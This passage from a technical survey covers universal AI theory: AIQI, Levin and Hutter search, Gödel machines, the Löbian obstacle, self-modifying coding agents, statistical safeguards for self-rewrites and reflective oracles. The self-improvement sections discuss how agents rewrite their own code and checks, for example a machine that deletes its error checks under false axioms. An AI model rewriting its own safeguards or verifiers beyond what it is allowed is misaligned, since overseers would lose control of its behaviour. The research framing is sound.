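AIQI lacks AIXI's guarantee of being self-optimising whenever some policy is. If another policy chose the agent's past actions, AIQI learns how well that policy did, which may mislead it about how well it could do itself. Suppose one opening move gives a reward of 1 if the agent follows it up correctly and 0 otherwise, while every other opening gives 0.2. If the earlier policy followed up correctly only one time in ten, AIQI values the good opening at 0.1 and avoids it.

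Kim and Lee tested a version of AIQI based on context trees against MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs of each. For the same computing time, AIQI earned more reward on all three, largely because it does not plan and so can take far more steps. They gave AIQI 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW 10,000, and reduced MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations on the grid to keep the running time manageable. MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance on these tasks with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiments set $N=H$, while the theorem requires a larger $N$, so they are stronger evidence for the method than for the theorem's guarantee.

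### Can an agent be both computable and optimal?

No computable agent, even one that randomizes its actions, comes close to optimal in every computable environment. Given the program for any such agent with two actions, one can build a computable environment that estimates the probability of each action to within 0.01 and rewards only the one it estimates to be less likely. The agent then earns at most 0.51 per step on average, however long it runs, while always taking the rewarded action would earn 1.

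This also shows that the uncomputability in AIQI's theorem comes from its grain-of-truth condition. A computable version of AIQI would fall short in the world designed against it, so its mixture cannot have a grain of truth for every computable environment. Kim and Lee meet the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers queries about programs, including programs that query the oracle itself. The oracles in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) are limit-computable, so this version of AIQI is about as computable as near-optimal AIXI.

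Limit-computability is weaker than computability in a way that matters in practice, because an agent, like a forecaster, has to stop waiting for its computation to converge at some point. If it uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, some world defeats it. The alternative is to narrow the class of worlds. The world in the proof has to run the agent's program at every step, so it needs at least as much computation as the agent does. The proof therefore doesn't apply to an agent that only has to deal with worlds that need less computation than it does, and the context-tree agents rely on such a restriction. It is still unknown how much an agent could achieve with a given amount of computation.

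Closeness to AIXI is also a poor measure of success until we specify the reference machine. No computable policy can stay close to AIXI's value after every history on the machine built around the halting problem, but an agent that does nothing can do so on a suitable dogmatic machine.

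## Can a program be provably best at solving problems or improving itself?

Levin's 1973 method for an easier class of problems already had an exponential factor like AIXItl's in its running time. Hutter later found a way to keep the factor from multiplying the running time, and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that could reduce the factor by rewriting its own code.

### Levin search

Levin's method is for inversion problems, where answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. Given $x$ and a quick program for a function $g$, the task is to find some $y$ with $g(y)=x$. If $g$ multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, for example, the task is to factorise $x$. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program $p$ a fraction $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time, and uses $g$ to check every output. It stops at the first correct answer. For any program $p$ that solves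 the problem, the total time is at most

$$2^{\ell(p)}\cdot \mathrm{time}^+_p(x)$$

where $\mathrm{time}^+_p(x)$ is the time $p$ takes on $x$ plus the time to check its answer.

Suppose a 20-bit program would solve the problem in one second, including the check. It gets about a millionth of the computing time, so Levin search may need 1,048,576 seconds, or about 12 days. For a 40-bit program, it may need about 35,000 years. However, this slowdown factor does not depend on $x$. If the best program's time grows with the square of the size of $x$, so does Levin search's, even if nobody has written that program.

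The exact shares matter less than one might expect. A simpler version gives half the steps to the first program on a list, half of the rest to the second, and so on. It is slower than the better search by at most a constant factor, even though programs far down the list get much smaller shares. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that the better search is itself a program on the list, so the simpler version runs it too.

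Levin search is no use when checking an answer takes too long. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) observes that an agent choosing a policy has this problem, because measuring a policy's lifetime reward requires running it for the agent's whole lifetime.

### Hutter search

Hutter's method does not check answers. It looks for a proof that a program is correct before relying on it. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as searching the space of proofs instead of the space of programs. The starting point is a program $p^*$ that performs the task, perhaps very slowly. Given an input $x$, the method runs three processes at once:

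1. Process A gets 10 per cent of the computing time and goes through all the proofs in a formal system. When it finds a proof that some program $p$ always gives the same output as $p^*$ and never takes longer than $t_p(x)$, it adds $p$ and $t_p$ to a list.
2. Process B gets another 10 per cent. It calculates the time bounds on the list for the actual input, dividing its time by length as Levin search does, and keeps track of the lowest bound so far.
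3. Process C gets the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then starts again with whichever program is now the best and runs it for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on. When a program finishes, C prints the output and stops everything.

Restarting costs at most a factor of 4, and C's 80 per cent share turns this into a factor of 5. Hutter proved that, for every program $p$ with a proof of the required kind, the whole method $M$ satisfies

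$$\mathrm{time}_M(x)\ \le\ 5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

Here $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the bound $t_p(x)$, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ are constants that depend on $p$ but not on $x$. The bound is often very quick to calculate. $M$ can compare programs by their bounds without running them all, so the exponential factor no longer multiplies the running time of $p$.

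The textbook method for multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices needs about $2n^3$ steps. If some undiscovered program provably needs at most $n^2\log n$ steps, then $M$ already takes little more than five times as long as that program on large enough matrices. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and faster ones. $M$ avoids this difficulty because it is compared only with programs that have proofs.

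The constants, though, are enormous:

$$d_p=40\cdot2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)},\qquad c_p=40\cdot 2^{\ell(\mathrm{proof})+1}\cdot O\big(\ell(\mathrm{proof})^2\big)$$

Most of $c_p$ is the time spent going through every proof up to the length of the one that $M$ needs. A proof of 100 bits would be about a dozen characters long, much too short to prove anything interesting about a program. Even for a proof this short, $c_p$ would be about $10^{36}$ steps, ignoring the factor hidden in the $O$. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need 32 billion years. Until A finds a proof, C runs $p^*$, so on any input of practical size $M$ would give the same answer as $p^*$ and take up to five times as long.

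If $p$ has no time bound that is quick to calculate, the running time of $p$ can serve as the bound, but the factor of 5 then becomes $5+d_p$. For a program and bound with a combined length of 40 bits, $d_p$ is about 44 trillion.

Hutter's theorem also limits how much speed a longer program can gain. $M$ consists of $p^*$ and a fixed amount of extra code, so $M$ is fairly short if $p^*$ is short. Apart from the terms with $d_p$ and $c_p$, no program with the required proofs, however long, is more than five times as fast as $M$.

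### The Gödel machine

Neither method can improve its own search, and Schmidhuber estimates that the slowdown hidden in their constants is typically far more than $10^{1000}$. His alternative, the Gödel machine, can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it proves that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher has the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability, and further axioms that describe:

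- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the initial contents of that memory, including the machine's own code;
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting;
- whatever the designers know about the environment, such as that its inputs follow some computable distribution;
- the utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

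A description of the machine's code inside that same code is not circular, since a program can be written to print its own source.

The searcher runs programs that write proofs, dividing its time among them as Levin search does, instead of listing proofs in order of length. This helps when a long proof has a simple structure. If a 30-bit program writes a proof of 10,000 bits, the search takes about $2^{30}$ times as long as the program does, whereas listing proofs in order of length would mean first checking about $2^{10{,}000}$ shorter candidates. The programs can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, which prevent invalid steps.

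The searcher is looking for a proof of a "target theorem" about a proposed new program. Let $b$ be a bit in the machine's memory that is 1 if the machine switches to the new program at time $t_1$ and 0 if it carries on as before. The target theorem is

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(b=1),\,Env(t_1)\big]\;>\;u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(b=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

where $u$ is the utility function, $s(t_1)\oplus(b=1)$ is the machine's state at time $t_1$ with the bit set to 1, and $Env(t_1)$ is the state of the environment. Time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof and switching both take time. If the machine finds a proof before then, it switches.

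According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, any such switch has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different rewrite, because the right-hand side of the inequality already includes everything the searcher might find later. Suppose a rewrite would double the machine's reward but delete the proof searcher, which would soon have found a way to triple the reward. Continuing the search is then better, so the target theorem is false and the machine should not be able to prove it. The left-hand side likewise includes any later changes the new program would make to itself.

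The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a safe rewrite also requires them to be true. For example, consistent axioms could wrongly imply that the memory never fails, and the machine might then prove that it should delete its error checks to save time. Schmidhuber suggests a probabilistic version for unreliable hardware. The optimality is also relative to the axioms and the initial searcher. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself.

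### How many useful changes have proofs?

In simple cases a proof is easy to find. Suppose that pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum reward, and that the machine starts with AIXItl, which has an extremely long set-up phase before it acts. A short proof can show that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. The machine also doesn't always have to calculate utilities. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, it may only need to prove that the change saves more time than it takes.

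*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that no program can decide, for every possible change, whether the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber had already acknowledged that some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, and replied that people could not do much about those either. This reply is unconvincing, because people often adopt useful methods without proving that they work. A participant in an online discussion, *AI reflection problem*, gives the example of RSA encryption, which a Gödel machine could not adopt even tentatively without a proof that it is unbreakable. The machine's axioms allow it to average over unknown environments, but they do not give it probabilities for unproved mathematical statements.

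Another participant asks whether the machine would ever make its first rewrite in a complicated world. A rewrite has to be better than waiting for any alternative, so the first one would probably have to be close to perfect. If the best strategy is uncomputable, or nobody can prove it is the best, the search may never end. A small change that keeps the proof searcher looks more promising, because the machine can keep improving. But to justify such a change, the machine has to reason about what its searcher will prove later, which Löb's theorem makes difficult.

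### The Löbian obstacle

A machine can't predict everything a more intelligent successor would do, because it would then already be as intelligent as the successor. It therefore has to judge the successor by general arguments. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this requirement the Vingean principle. For machines that rely on proofs, the natural argument is that the successor will act only when it has proved the action is good, and that whatever it proves is true.

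Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examine this argument for a simple agent. The agent has a safe default action and a clever but untrusted component that suggests others. It accepts a suggestion only with a proof, in some theory $T$, that the expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Anyone who believes the theorems of $T$ can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. For the agent to draw the same conclusion about a successor of the same design, $T$ would have to prove

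$$\Box_T\varphi\ \rightarrow\ \varphi$$

for the relevant statements $\varphi$, where $\Box_T\varphi$ means that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Suppose $T$ could prove this for every statement, and let $\varphi$ be $0=1$. Then $T$ would prove that it never proves $0=1$, and hence that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem goes further. If $T$ proves $\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ for even a single statement, then it already proves $\varphi$.

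Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. It prevents the agent from using this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. A Gödel machine compares a rewrite with carrying on unchanged, and the obstacle affects both sides because carrying on amounts to handing over to a copy. The machine cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they were, the unchanged machine could "prove" that any rewrite was good, and might happen to pick the best one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove that a given action is strictly better than carrying on. Their argument does not seem to apply to the lever example, because even the best later rewrite could not recover the reward lost by waiting.

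Simply letting the agent trust its own proofs would make matters worse. Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to press a button, at any time. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway, so waiting seems fine. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses standard set theory does press the button, because it cannot assume that its later proofs will be correct and so cannot justify waiting in this way. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle must avoid this paradox.

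### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest solution uses a series of theories. $T_0$ is standard set theory, and each $T_{n+1}$ adds the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve another successor in this way.

Fallenstein found a better series in 2013. It is infinite, all its theories are sound, and each trusts the *next* one, so the rewrites need never stop. However, the trust covers only statements that a condition holds at every time, and a program must be able to check the condition for any particular time. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time $t$" is such a condition. Comparisons of discounted reward can also take this form if the utilities and discount weights are computable, since the weight remaining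 after any step limits how much later rewards can matter. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form, so these theories do not support the reasoning in the paradox.

In the online discussion, participants considered requiring a machine to prove only that its successor proves the same theorems. That would let the machine copy its theorem prover. One participant objected that the machine could not copy the rule it used to approve the copy, because that rule assumes the prover is consistent.

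Another suggestion was to have an unchangeable program $M$ search for proofs and use them to improve a second program, $O$, which takes all the actions. $M$ could find many easy improvements to $O$ without having to rely on a new version of itself. Although $M$ could never become faster, it might turn $O$ into a program that modifies itself. The design assumes that $O$ cannot damage $M$'s hardware, which may be false if both programs are part of the world $O$ acts on.

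Assigning probabilities to statements might also help. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a logic that does this, and *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the goal as building successors that trust as much mathematics as the original agent does. Fallenstein later found that the procrastination paradox arises in this system in almost the same form. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but this alone does not give an agent a reason to trust its successor.

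Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch proofs that certain agents which maximise expected utility would have no reason to modify themselves. In the easiest case, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the second policy is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent never has to trust a later version of itself, because it makes all its decisions in a single calculation. The first proof for an agent that makes its decisions one at a time has to assume that the agent already considers its later choices well coordinated, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then try to replace it with weaker ones.

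Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They studied proofs because formal proof was the best available model of how an agent could reason about its successors in general terms.

### Replacing proof with tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that modifies itself based on test scores. It begins with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the record of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new agent takes the test, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

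After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which tests changes to existing Python code, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Results were worse when the original agent made all the changes or when each change had to build on the latest agent. The archive helps because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible.

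Unlike a Gödel machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine has no guarantee that a change is an improvement. It also relies on the assumption that agents with higher coding scores are better at improving themselves. It can rewrite less of itself than a Gödel machine can, since the language model and the rules for managing the archive stay fixed.

Choosing the agent with the highest score also favours lucky agents. If 80 agents each attempted 60 tasks, with a 50 per cent chance of solving each one, the best score would typically be about 65 per cent. Tests on new tasks give a fairer estimate of the chosen agent's ability.

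Later systems have reached higher scores. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, solved 56.7 per cent of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine solved 78.3 per cent of a set with the same name, and 93.3 per cent of Polyglot. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports these figures and notes that the systems used different language models, so better models may account for much of the progress.

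Darzi and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They gave each search method the same language models and the same number of test attempts, and scored the final agents on tasks the search had not used. One method chose which agent to modify next as the Huxley–Gödel Machine does. Before running an edit, their own method predicted how good it would be from its text and the parent agent's score. The table gives the percentage of new tasks solved, averaged over twelve runs.

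| Agent | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o | Polyglot, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 22.0 |
| Best of 96 trial edits | 85.1 | 60.6 | 82.8 | 24.2 |
| Huxley–Gödel selection | 86.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 25.7 |
| Predicting edits | 86.6 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |

Both searches improved on the starting agent by about 4 to 8 points. Picking the best of 96 early edits gave between 1.6 and 3.2 points, so some of the gain did not require a long chain of self-modification. The differences between the two searches are small, and on HumanEval+ they could be due to chance.

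The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang). This could keep the tests from becoming too easy, but a rising score no longer proves that the agents are improving by a fixed standard.

### A limit on the risk of bad changes

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, restore part of the guarantee. Their system tests each proposed version against the current one on fresh data and adopts it only if the evidence is strong enough. Using the usual 5 per cent significance level every time would not be safe, because after 40 worthless proposals the chance of having accepted at least one could be 87 per cent. Wu and colleagues instead make the standard stricter with each attempt. One option is to allow the $k$th test an error probability of

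$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most $\delta$, however many proposals there are. With $\delta=0.05$, the error probability is at most 2.5 per cent for the first test and 0.045 per cent for the tenth.

In one experiment, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method over 40 rounds. When it accepted changes based on only eight sampled comparisons, it adopted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5 per cent of runs.

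Strong evidence can require many comparisons. With the simplest test that Wu and colleagues describe, about 2,400 fresh comparisons give a ten-point improvement a 90 per cent chance of passing on the first attempt. For a one-point improvement, the figure is about 236,000, far more than the number of tasks in a typical coding benchmark. Other tests may need fewer.

A Statistical Gödel Machine is not guaranteed to find any improvements, and the ones it accepts need not be the best available. It compares versions by their average score on a chosen test, whereas the original Gödel machine compares all the future consequences of switching and not switching. A version with a good average can also still be wrong on particular inputs. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example with two rules. The first is true when exactly one of a number's last two binary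 digits is 1, and the second is true when the third-last digit is 1. The rules agree on 3, 5 and 6 but not on 1, so a learner tested only on 3, 5 and 6 could have the wrong rule and a perfect score.

The guarantee also depends on a part of the system that the machine is not allowed to rewrite, which includes the evaluator, the test data and the record of how much of the error allowance it has used. As with the fixed prover, the machine so never has to decide whether to trust a new verifier. Any change to the verifier needs a separate argument from outside the system. Two frameworks from 2026 build on or overlap with this approach. SEA combines similar statistical tests with a broader agent design, but has no proof that the combination stays safe when the agent's own changes alter the data it encounters. Safe Harness gives guarantees for runs of limited length, and distinguishes failing to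 propose good changes from failing to gather enough evidence for them.

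## Can universal agents model other agents like themselves?

An agent may have to reason about agents like itself, such as the successors a Gödel machine writes or other players in a game that are reasoning about it. Suppose two AIXI agents play against each other and see each other's moves. Each is part of the other's environment. AIXI's mixture contains only lower semicomputable environments, and an environment that reveals another AIXI's moves isn't one of them, so neither agent's mixture contains its true environment. The theorem that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions assumes that the mixture contains the true environment, so it doesn't apply here. The agents might still predict each other well, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

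Adding the second agent to the first agent's hypotheses would not help. The addition would change the first agent's mixture and therefore its best policy, which might then be missing from the second agent's hypotheses. Adding the new policy there could change the second agent's policy, and so on. A solution needs a class of policies that contains the best policies for agents whose hypotheses come from that class. Finding a large and interesting class of this kind is the grain of truth problem, which Hutter ranked as the most important of his 28 open problems.

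### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The problem comes from game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player has beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted payoff. Kalai and Lehrer said that these beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They proved that in this case play comes close to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy.

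The grain of truth makes each player's forecasts accurate, and the best reply to an accurate forecast is nearly the best reply to the real strategies. Forecasts about moves that nobody makes can stay wrong, but in repeated games where every player sees all the moves, some true equilibrium still produces almost the same play. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that this equilibrium result fails in more general games, as Kalai and Lehrer themselves showed in 1995.

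In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the class contains, for every $t$, the strategy "cooperate until step $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever", along with the version that never defects first. A patient player who expects the other to start defecting at step 10 does best to start at step 9, and that strategy is also in the class.

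Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that a class of strategies can lose the grain of truth property when tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added. After both players have defected, a player who suspects the other is playing tit-for-tat may do best to cooperate once and restart cooperation, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this. For 22 years researchers knew only small classes with a grain of truth, and several proved that larger ones could not have certain natural properties.

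### An oracle that answers questions about itself

If each player tried to predict the other by running the other's program, the first would simulate the second simulating the first, without end. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle in 2015 to avoid this regress. A query consists of an input $x$, a number $p$ and a program $T$ that can use random bits and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if $T$ prints 1 on input $x$ with probability above $p$, and no if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

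If the oracle could not answer randomly, a simple program would produce a contradiction. It asks the oracle whether its own chance of printing 1 is greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and the answer would be false. Always answering no fails in the same way. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability $r$, the program prints 1 with probability $1-r$. If $r$ were below 1/2, the chance of a 1 would be above 1/2, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time. If $r$ were above 1/2, it would have to answer no every time. Only $r=1/2$ is consistent, and then the program's chance of printing 1 equals the threshold in the query.

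The oracle must also handle programs that run forever. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops. The oracle fixes some number between 0.5 and 0.7 and answers every query as though that were the program's probability of printing 1. Binary search can find this number to within a thousandth in about ten queries. Every program therefore defines a full probability distribution, without the missing probability that complicates $M$.

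The first proof that reflective oracles exist was not constructive. Leike and colleagues then found a reflective oracle that is limit-computable. Their procedure lists all the queries and, at stage $k$, assigns rounded answer probabilities to the first $k$ of them. It checks these probabilities by running the queried programs for $k$ steps, and backtracks if it finds a contradiction. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every answer probability converges.

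### Why the best agent stays in the class

The solution replaces AIXI's class of environments with the class of environments that a program can generate using a fixed reflective oracle. The argument that this class contains its own best agents has five steps.

1. List all the programs that take a history and an action and produce a percept. The oracle fills any gaps in their output, so each program defines a proper environment. Every computable environment is in the class.
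2. Form a Bayes mixture of the class. A program with the oracle can generate an environment that is everywhere at least as large as this weighted average, so the class contains an environment that dominates all the others.
3. Use the oracle to calculate this environment's forecasts to any accuracy. Rewards beyond a long enough horizon hardly matter, so the program can also calculate the value of each action to any accuracy.
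4. Let the oracle settle ties. For actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1, write a program that prints 1 with probability
$$\tfrac12\big(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1\big)$$
and ask whether this is greater than 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, the answer is yes, and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but either action is then optimal.
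5. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore itself a program that uses the oracle. Combining several such agents with a computable game gives another program of the kind listed in step 1.

Ties between action values kept AIXI's actions from being limit-computable. The oracle avoids this difficulty because it never has to determine whether the values are equal.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses the same closure for pure prediction, and the result is relevant to the problem of partial patterns. If a computable rule always correctly predicts some of the bits, the reflective class contains a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the universal predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The predictor therefore dominates this hypothesis. Since the two have equal surprise on the other bits, the predictor's total surprise on the bits covered by the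 rule is at most the length of the rule plus a constant. The normalised universal prior has no such guarantee.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both players choose at random with equal odds. This seems to be a problem for Bayesian agents, because an agent that maximises expected reward never needs to randomise. But if one player settled into a predictable pattern, the other would learn it and win every round.

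When an agent with a reflective oracle expects heads and tails to be equally good, it chooses according to the oracle's random answer. The other agent can use the same oracle, but each query gets a fresh random answer, so that agent can learn the odds of each move but not which one will be played. Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor proved in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that Bayesian agents of this kind satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game that they know. In matching pennies, agents that care almost entirely about the next round come to choose heads or tails at random with approximately equal odds. The 2016 paper had claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covered this case without proving that its conditions held. It also wrongly claimed that every agent must know that the others are Bayesian.

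Two earlier impossibility results seem to rule this out. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if payoffs include tiny random amounts, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players don't randomise and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so payoffs cannot vary by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make two values exactly equal by filling in the output of programs that never halt.

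John Nachbar's results assume, roughly, that for every randomised policy the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised policy gives at least some minimum probability. The reflective class violates this assumption. One of its policies queries the oracle at step $t$ to find what the $t$-th program would do, then does the opposite, so every deterministic policy in the class takes a different action from it at some step.

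### Games that the agents have to learn

Agents with a grain of truth, meaning that the truth is among their hypotheses, may still fail to play optimally if they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which neither player knows that the game is matching pennies or that there is another player. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. Both have a grain of truth and correctly predict everything that happens, but each has a dogmatic prior that keeps it to its current policy, so neither adapts.

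Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that each agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1. The proof treats the game and the other players as one environment in the reflective class, where Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. The guarantee has the same limits as for a single agent, and the agents might not learn how the others would react to moves that nobody makes.

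These strategies can be limit-computable because a reflective oracle can be. Leike and colleagues stated this result in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues gave more complete proofs that also handle larger sets of actions directly. The same strategies work in every computable game with a given number of players, including games that never repeat a situation and games where players have private information. However, the prior's weights must sum to one, and a program must be able to calculate them to any accuracy. Weights of the form $2^{-K(\nu)}$ meet neither condition, and an agent that tried to sample from them might never get a sample.

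Wyeth and colleagues also used the oracle to build a class that contains the policy of Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions. Catt and colleagues had only assumed that such a class exists. They also made an assumption about actions that the agent does not take, and this assumption does not always hold. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses dogmatic beliefs to construct a reference machine and a computable environment for which Self-AIXI never converges to the best policy.

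### Agents that meet copies of themselves

In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues proposed a different oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It is a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs that can all query the mixture's forecasts. They proved that a consistent version exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives each program positive weight, but they do not know whether it is unique.

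| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| A query asks about | The output of any chosen program | The forecast of the universal mixture |
| Probability lost to programs that never halt | The oracle assigns it to possible outputs | The mixture leaves it out |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Planning | Exact, with an infinite horizon | Approximate, with a finite horizon |

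The last restriction arises because each program must set a limit on its queries before it produces the next bit. The agents can still plan further ahead and more accurately as they age.

These agents also predict their own actions and percepts as a single sequence, so an agent's own choice can be evidence about what others will do. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself, and thinks the copy will make the same move with probability $p$. Cooperating is then worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $p+3(1-p)$, so the agent cooperates if $p$ is above 3/4. An agent that treats the copy's move as independent of its own always defects, because defecting gains 1 whatever the copy does. Decision theorists disagree about which agent is right. Meulemans and colleagues favor the agent that treats its own choice as evidence, partly because it predicts the way sequence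 models do.

They also argue that a universal prior leads an agent to expect such similarities. Leaving aside the rules of the game, a world with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while a world with two unrelated 1,000-bit agents takes about 2,000. The world with the copy therefore has about $2^{1000}$ times the weight of a world with any particular unrelated partner. They prove that on every reference machine, some policies and environments are linked in this way to an arbitrarily high degree.

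The theorems show that the agents converge to a state in which each plays its best reply according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. This does not guarantee that copies will cooperate. An agent that always defects gets no evidence about what its copy would have done if the agent had cooperated, so its belief about that can stay wrong.

### Which oracle do the agents share?

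All these results require the agents to use the same oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in how they break ties and what output they assign to programs that never halt, so an agent with one oracle may lie outside the class defined by another. Wyeth and colleagues call this shared-oracle assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate agents. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

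No reflective oracle is computable. Some are not even limit-computable, because any probability distribution is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. Every computable distribution belongs to the class of every reflective oracle, but nobody knows whether any other distribution belongs to all of these classes. It is also open whether every solution to the grain of truth problem must resemble a reflective oracle. In practice, agents would have to stop approximating the oracle at some point. Two agents that stopped at different points could use different answers, and the convergence theorems do not cover that case.

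The results also do not recover ordinary AIXI. The agents in the 2016 solution use a different mixture, whose forecasts depend on the oracle's arbitrary choices about programs that never halt. The reflective universal inductor is closer to Solomonoff's method in this respect, but its agents cannot plan exactly over an infinite horizon as AIXI does. With a limit-computable oracle, the reflective class also excludes worlds that reveal the moves of an ordinary AIXI, because those moves are not limit-computable in general. Some stronger oracle would bring a given AIXI into the class, and the reflective agent could then learn to predict it. However, AIXI would still have no guarantee of learning to predict the reflective agent.

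## What goes wrong when the agent is part of its world?

A reflective oracle lets an agent predict other agents as powerful as itself, but the theory still places the agent's own computation outside the world. AIXI sends actions to the environment and receives percepts, and the environment cannot affect it in any other way. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but cannot be harmed by anything in the game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic". A real AI system is an embedded agent, because it runs on a computer that other parts of the world can heat, reprogram or crush.

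### Anvils, radiation and heat

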